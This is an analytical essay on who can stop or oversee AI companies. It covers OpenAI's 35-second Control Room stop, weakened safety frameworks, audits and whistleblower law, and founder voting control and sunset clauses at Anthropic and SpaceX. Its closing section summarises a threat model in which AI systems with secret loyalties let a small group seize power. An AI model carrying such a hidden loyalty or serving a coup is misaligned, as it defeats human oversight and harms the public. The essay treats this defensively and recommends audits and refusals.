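OpenAI now has the technical means to stop its research models quickly. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced on 9 November 2026. Every research job gets an identification number, and each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether that number is still authorised. After an instruction to stop a job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests. Any job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to run.

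This is a serious improvement, because the stop no longer depends on the misbehaving job's cooperation. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only after someone or something decides to intervene. That decision took weeks in the summer. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not disclosed independent test results or how often it has used the system. Researchers and monitoring software can order a stop, but the published descriptions do not mention the committee.

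A trial run could show whether the committee can use its power to stop work. The chair would order a halt to a real but unimportant job or release, and an outside observer would record whom the chair had to call, whether that person obeyed without first asking the chief executive, and how long the model kept running. A second exercise could plant a harmless fake incident and measure how long the news takes to reach the chair. The company would lose a few hours of work to the two exercises. The date should be a surprise, because management could prepare for a drill it knew was coming, and the observer should publish failures as well as successes.

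### When management can rewrite its own rules

An overseer who enforces a safety policy needs the policy to stay in place. OpenAI promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, and to update it before any model reached the Critical level. By September 2026 the framework was 17 months old and did not mention the new corporate structure, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI had meanwhile placed its model Astra at the Critical level for hacking and was devising safeguards as it went. A board can hardly hold management to standards that have not been written, though this looks more like neglect than a deliberate plan, since OpenAI had announced a rewrite in August.

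In May 2026 OpenAI also published a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the older framework. The new framework mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, while the older one also covers models that OpenAI uses internally. The new framework also omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. Under it OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas the older framework provides for outside testing. Of the two, the new framework is the one that California can penalise OpenAI for breaking.

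SB 53 lets companies revise their promises. A large developer must publish its framework, follow it, and explain material changes within 30 days. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the law asks a company to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. His group had accused OpenAI of failing to meet even that standard when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 but later asked California to go further. However, an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

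Anthropic dropped a more famous promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling increasingly dangerous models. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic replaced the pledge with published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

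The argument is reasonable as a claim about what helps the world, and an honest conditional promise may be better than a firm one that nobody expects the company to keep. But the pledge was supposed to withstand competition. The new condition also depends on judging who is ahead, and management is best placed to make that judgement and has the most to gain from it. OpenAI's pauses later in the year are some evidence that a leading developer can stop alone without disaster, though they lasted weeks, and a six-month pause might go very differently.

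Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees could therefore advise on amendments but not block them. The trust also had vacancies that winter, and its appointees were probably still a minority on the board. If Anthropic published the trustees' advice on each change, outsiders could judge whether the consultation makes any difference.

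A company could let management tighten safety rules freely but require the overseer's written consent to weaken them. Many revisions, including Anthropic's, do both, so the overseer should have to approve any revision that removes a commitment. OpenAI's memorandum with California comes close to such a rule. Under it, the Group needs the Foundation's approval to amend its corporate governance guidelines, but the memorandum does not mention the Preparedness Framework. The committee's approval right may well cover the framework, but that again depends on an unpublished contract.

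A contract proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues would partly address Anthropic's worry about stopping alone. Its binding stops would take effect only after a set number of developers had signed, as with some treaties. No developer would then be bound alone, although one that never signed would remain free to race.

### Four tests for a company's answer

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI company to say publicly who can stop a system, who outside the company checks that decision, and what happens when development moves faster than the checks. They want each answer to include a named person responsible for the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and either a stop that someone has used or tested or an honest statement that no one has. The table applies these tests to OpenAI's power to halt a release.

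| Test | What OpenAI or its directors have made public | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A named person | Altman or a delegate decides on releases, and Kolter chairs the committee. The owner of each particular decision, including the pauses, is unknown | Partly met |
| A date | The memorandum took effect in October 2025 | Met |
| A number | Two formal requests for delay by May 2026, but no count of decisions that changed after a challenge | Partly met |
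| A stop somebody has used or tested | Two delays, according to sworn testimony, with no details and no independent test | Met, on Kolter's word |

A response has to pass all four, so OpenAI falls short. It could probably pass within a week by publishing a few pages. Most of the favourable evidence became public only because Musk sued and Kolter had to testify. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops. Many stops can mean that overseers are vigilant or that earlier work was careless.

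The paper is less convincing in its claim that no laboratory appears to have described anyone outside the company who can stop anything. OpenAI's committee belongs to a separate legal entity and can halt a release. It is a committee of a board made up mostly of the Group's own directors, so one could argue that it is hardly outside the company, but the paper should have made that argument. The tests also measure openness more than safety. A company could satisfy them by naming a weak official, dating the appointment and truthfully reporting that the official had never stopped anything. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. The paper also concedes that no theory it cites proves its measures would work.

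### Help from outside management

Internal auditors can help an overseer find out what is happening inside a company. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, recommends a team that checks whether the company's risk management works and reports to the board of directors instead of to executives. In the common "three lines" model, the people who build a product manage its risks first, specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resembles the specialists in this model because it advises the leaders who make the decisions. Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Schuett warns that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the auditors' value depends on whether they can recognise bad practices.

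Whistleblower law protects people who report problems that an audit misses. SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and pass the reports to their directors at least once a quarter, though a quarterly summary could have reached directors only after the attack on Hugging Face.

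Evaluators who work inside the company might be quicker. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Anthropic cited bank supervision as its model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors don't depend on the bank for their pay, can escalate from questions to orders, and can ultimately forbid an action. The evaluators would have none of these advantages. The paper suggests paying them from a pooled fund and giving them a short list of actions they could halt, such as training runs above a certain size.

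Illinois has made audits compulsory, so management cannot cancel them when they become inconvenient. But the audited company usually pays the auditor, an arrangement that can fail badly, as it did when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's books. An auditor's findings also help an overseer only if they arrive before the release and somebody has the power to act on them.

The White House accord of September 2026 is the weakest of these supports because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

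| Support | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company | The board | The board |
| California's whistleblower law | The company runs the reporting channel | Directors, or the authorities if the employee goes to them | Directors, and the attorney general if the company broke the law |
| Embedded evaluators | Unsettled, with no independent fund so far | The evaluators and the company, and the public if they may publish | The company |
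| Illinois's required audits | Usually the audited company | Depends on what the law makes the company disclose | The state can insist on the audit |
| White House accord | Presumably the companies | Presumably each company's board committee | The companies themselves |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release but may see very little. Embedded evaluators could keep it informed, because they would see what employees see, though they could not stop anything themselves. Their contracts could require them to send each report to the committee and management at the same time, and let only the committee end their work early.

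## Limiting how long insider control lasts

Outside shareholders at Anthropic and SpaceX cannot vote out the companies' leaders, even if evaluators, auditors or safety committees say those leaders are wrong. A *sunset* is a rule that limits how long such an arrangement lasts by ending special voting rights on a set date or when a set event occurs. Anthropic has a sunset for its founders' share, though it may not take effect for decades. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set no date.

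### Four kinds of sunset

| Kind | When the special votes end | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | A set number of years after the listing | Whether the date suits the company, since it may come too early for a good founder and too late to stop a bad one |
| Departure | When founders quit, die or lose their posts | Who counts as a founder, who decides that one has left, and whether successors may take over |
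| Shareholding | When founders own less than a set part of the company | How to count options, gifts to charity and shares without votes |
| Renewal by vote | At a set date, unless shareholders extend them | Who may vote, and whether the founders' own shares count |

Many large investors want unequal voting rights to end by a set date unless shareholders vote to extend them. In a 2026 letter to SpaceX, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other asset owners, asked for equal voting rights within seven years of a listing, unless the holders of each class of stock agree to an extension.

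If everyone voted, Anthropic's founders could win a vote to extend insider control with the support of only about 36% of the other Class A shares. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven founders holds about 3.2% of the Class A stock after the offering, or roughly 22% together. That is about twice their share of the whole company, because partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N shares instead. A renewal vote is a much better test if the insiders' own shares do not count.

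A sunset tied to founders' shareholdings has a different weakness, because founders can sometimes sell shares without losing votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg casts about 60% of the votes with about 13% of the shares, according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). In October 2026 Meta announced that it would give every shareholder new non-voting shares, which Zuckerberg could sell while keeping all his voting power. A stockholder challenged the plan in Delaware, where the founders of the internet company Cloudflare were already in court over a similar one, according to a lawyer's newsletter, The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A shareholding sunset should therefore depend on the founders' share of the profits, which falls whenever they sell.

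### Whether founder control gets worse with age

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued that the costs of founder control grow with time. *Dual-class* companies have one kind of share with more votes than another. A founder may be the best person to lead such a company at first, but decades later, when the technology has changed and the founder may be past their best, they still have the same votes. Founders also tend to sell shares over time, so they bear less of the cost of their own mistakes. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed ending the extra votes after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected with the founder vote to keep them.

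Founders are unlikely to give up control voluntarily when it starts to hurt the company. Suppose, for illustration, that ending a founder's control would add $10 billion to a company's value, and that the founder would not give it up for less than $500 million. A founder who owns 10% would gain $1 billion and have reason to step aside, but one who owns 2% would gain only $200 million and have reason to stay in control. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company and have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, as The Straits Times reported, which would leave them with about 2%. The pledge gives them less personal reason to chase profit, but also less to step aside if the company would do better without them.

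Studies of company values give Bebchuk and Kastiel some support. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared American dual-class companies that had listed since 1980 with similar companies that had equal votes. The dual-class companies were worth more relative to their assets at listing, but this advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, presented his office's analysis of 157 dual-class companies that had listed over fifteen years. Seven or more years after listing, those without a sunset traded at a significant discount to those with one. Only companies that listed in the first half of the period were old enough for that comparison, so its sample was small.

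By contrast, MSCI, which compiles share indexes, found in 2018 that companies with unequal voting rights had outperformed the rest of the market over the previous decade. Both findings can be true, because investors who pay a low price for shares in a founder-controlled company can still earn a high return. In *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon objected that any fixed time limit is arbitrary and preferred rules linked to events in the founder's career or shareholding.

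These studies give an ordinary company a reasonable basis for reviewing founder control after seven to ten years. They are less useful for Anthropic, whose founders say they may deliberately sacrifice value. A falling share price could mean that the founders have become complacent or are keeping a dangerous model off the market.

### How Anthropic's founder share ends

According to The Legal 500, the first of Anthropic's seven prospectus drafts had no founder share, and a later one added it without an end date. The sunset depends on departures. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* gives the terms, which work in this order:

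1. Fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC.
2. The number stays below three for 90 consecutive days.
3. A transition period of 450 days begins.
4. Anthropic redeems the founders' Class F share and the employees' Class E shares for nothing.

Five of the seven founders have to leave before the count starts, and the waiting periods add 540 days, or nearly 18 months. If a third member rejoined on the 89th day, the count would presumably restart.

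To estimate how long this could take, suppose each founder leaves at a steady rate r, independently of the others. With seven in place, the first departure takes 1/(7r) years on average, the next takes 1/(6r), and so on, so the average wait for the fifth is (1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3)/r, or about 1.09/r years. If r is 5% a year, the wait is about 22 years, and the founder share would disappear around 2050. At 10%, it would disappear around 2039. The true rate may be lower than either figure, since at 5% there was only about a 17% chance that all seven would still be there after five years, as they were. But a serious quarrel could drive out several founders at once.

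All of this assumes that a departed founder is not replaced. The September draft that The Straits Times described also counted the founders' successors, while International Business Times mentions only founders in its account of the public filing. If a founder can name a successor who counts, the group could keep replacing its members indefinitely and the sunset might never begin. The charter's definition of a successor is worth checking first, because it could matter more than the 90 days and the 450 days together.

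Who counts as a founder is also a legal choice. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and, according to the prospectus, is often called a co-founder, but Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that he is not a member of Founder LLC.

The choice of who judges whether there is "cause" to remove a founder matters most when only three founders are left. If the members judge one another, the other two have a strong reason to overlook the third's misconduct, because removing that person would start the countdown to the end of their own power. The trustees would not have this reason to overlook misconduct.

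Members can also drop out by selling too many shares, but it is unclear whether a gift counts as a sale. If it does, founders who keep their charitable pledges might lose their votes in Founder LLC, and if it does not, they could give away four-fifths of their shares and remain members. A founder can also give shares away and still vote them. According to Financial Express, Dario Amodei can already vote about 4.6 million shares that belong to charitable funds, a tiny part of the company, under proxies that cannot be revoked.

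One clause helps the public before the sunset. The Legal 500 reports that if the founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in proportion to everyone else's votes. With six or four founders left, an even split would let the Class A holders decide.

### Who takes over from Anthropic's founders

The end of the founder share would shift control of Anthropic from seven founders to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees choose their own successors. The public would not gain control. The trust would still elect four of the seven directors, and Class A holders would elect the other three. On thezvi, Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. The trust would also be harder to overrule than it is now, because the employees' Class E shares would disappear along with the founder share, and on his reading the founders need those employees to overrule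 it.

The seven directors would then serve staggered three-year terms in groups of two, two and three. If the shareholders' three seats fell into different groups, shareholders would need three annual meetings to replace all three directors. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can remove directors of a staggered board mid-term only for cause. KSL notes that major American companies have mostly moved towards electing every director every year this century.

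Anthropic's staggered board defends against hostile takeovers, but it adds little protection while the trust exists, because a buyer who acquired every Class A share could still elect only three directors. The staggered terms would matter if the trust's share disappeared, because a buyer would need two annual meetings to win a majority. Anthropic could let shareholders elect their three directors every year while the trust lasts, and stagger the terms only if it ends.

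### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX's share structure gives Elon Musk control of the company. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. investingLive (2026), citing the prospectus of 20 May 2026, reported that Musk held 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes. Pension fund overseers who objected to the structure put his share at 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity, according to Fortune (2026).

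A founder whose shares carry ten votes each usually loses majority control after selling enough of them. SpaceX has a provision that prevents this in board elections. The Council of Institutional Investors, citing the amended prospectus, wrote that Class B holders elect 51% of the directors as long as a single Class B share exists. Musk could sell almost all his shares and still choose most of the board, provided he kept most of the remaining Class B shares. Those shares lose their extra votes only when a holder transfers them, so he largely decides when his control of the board ends.

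Only SpaceX's Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, chair or director, so his dismissal would require his own vote. Bebchuk told Reuters that the provision was "not common" (*SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, Miami Herald). Normally the board decides whether to dismiss a chief executive, and a controlling shareholder relies on the power to replace the board. At SpaceX, even directors Musk had chosen could not dismiss him, whereas four of Anthropic's directors can dismiss Dario Amodei.

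Both are controlled companies, but Anthropic uses that status only for an exemption covering one committee. SpaceX told investors that it intended to use exemptions from the requirements to have a majority of independent directors and fully independent nominating and pay committees.

SpaceX's own *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), which it issued for buyers in seven European countries, confirms that it is a Texas corporation. It moved there from Delaware in February 2024. Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, connects the move with a Delaware court's decision to cancel Musk's pay package at Tesla, which a later ruling restored. The Council described what the move would mean for shareholders:

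- Shareholders need 3% of the stock to sue directors on the company's behalf. At the $1.25 trillion valuation of the xAI deal, that is $37.5 billion, more than many pension funds manage in total.
- To put a proposal to a vote, they must hold 3% of the voting shares for six months and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes.
- Nearly all disputes go to the Texas Business Court or, failing that, to compulsory arbitration, and shareholders cannot bring them as a group.

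The Council sent its letter on 9 June, three days before SpaceX began trading. Investors could have refused to buy, but Whitehead explains that this threat was weak because Nasdaq's new rule lets a very large company join its main index after 15 trading days instead of three months. Funds that track the index must then buy the shares, whatever they think of the charter.

xAI had once promised more. Musk incorporated it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation with the purpose of having a positive impact on society and the environment. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required an outsider to assess its compliance every year and the company to publish a report. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, state records show that xAI gave up this status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal dispute with OpenAI. The duty had therefore been gone for almost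 two years when SpaceX bought the company. Nobody independent of Musk seems to have been in a position to prevent the change, and the public found out from journalists.

### The founders' case for staying

Founders who keep control indefinitely say that outsiders would make worse decisions. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that it may act against their "short, medium or long-term financial interests" for its mission. In 2024, when Amazon and Google were its main backers, TIME described the danger that such companies might obtain its technology or press it to cut corners. Anthropic also fears that an authoritarian buyer could acquire it.

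On this view, a fixed end date is dangerous. A hostile buyer could prepare for it years in advance, and directors might start to please their future owners long before the date. An AI company may also be most valuable when its systems are most dangerous, and the end date could put control up for sale at that moment. Whitehead, a critic of founder control, grants that its defenders have a point, since most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper.

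Anthropic's trust already addresses much of this. Neither investors nor a buyer can take over the board while the trustees elect most of it, and a merger needs the board's approval. The founder share matters mainly when the trust's directors and the investors both want something the founders oppose. That protection could be valuable if the trustees turned out to be foolish or captured. But it is a narrower purpose than keeping Anthropic out of the wrong hands, and it hardly requires a majority that could last until 2050.

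The argument from stewardship also assumes that the founders won't change their minds, and Musk's record gives reason to doubt this. In early 2024 he wrote that he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla, "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". By the summer of 2026 SpaceX had gone public with a charter under which nobody could overturn him. xAI's public purpose had lasted little more than a year. Anthropic's founders have been far more consistent, but they too dropped a pledge, which was to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. People can have honest reasons for changing their minds, and sometimes they should, but someone else may need to judge whether the reasons are good.

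Unlike a departure sunset, a renewal vote addresses the risk that a founder changes but stays, because shareholders decide at regular intervals whether the founders still deserve the trust they were originally given. To meet Anthropic's worry about hostile buyers, the company could let the trustees vote alongside shareholders who are not insiders, and keep the special voting rights unless both groups want to end them. Investors alone could not then remove the founders simply for being too cautious.

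### If the founders no longer need their staff

A founder with a majority of the votes still depends on employees to carry out decisions, and employees can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this limit. In the past, anyone trying to seize power needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and many attempts failed because these groups refused. AI systems that can do the same work could let a very small group act alone.

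The paper describes three dangers. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could secretly train a system to serve one person while it appears to serve everybody. A few people could also keep the strongest capabilities, such as hacking or military planning, to themselves. The paper considers the heads of AI companies as well as heads of state. It forecasts what could happen with more capable systems, and nobody has shown that any founder intends to do any of this.

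Seven years may be too long to wait if the forecast is right. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founder share to remain in force past the date by which the company anticipates the singularity, the point at which AI progress would transform the world beyond prediction. He also reads the prospectus as saying that the core business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors. The studies of dual-class companies measure a slow decline over many years, but the danger described in *AI-Enabled Coups* could appear within one or two. A company could therefore hold the first renewal vote once AI systems can do most of its research without human help, even if the fixed date is still years away. Outside evaluators, not management, should decide when that has happened.

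Limiting insiders' voting power solves only part of the problem, because a chief executive with a loyal automated workforce might ignore a shareholder vote. The public also could not tell from outside whether a model had a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties, sharing access to powerful capabilities among several parties, and training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. Voting control still matters because the people who hold it help choose the directors who enforce such rules.

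The number of people who hold control also matters. Musk needs nobody's agreement at SpaceX, while the number who have to agree at Anthropic falls from four to two as founders leave, possibly in the same years that employees lose their leverage. If Anthropic started the countdown when fewer than five founders remained, three people would normally have to agree until then. If each founder had a 5% chance of leaving each year, the countdown would start after about 10 years on average instead of 22.
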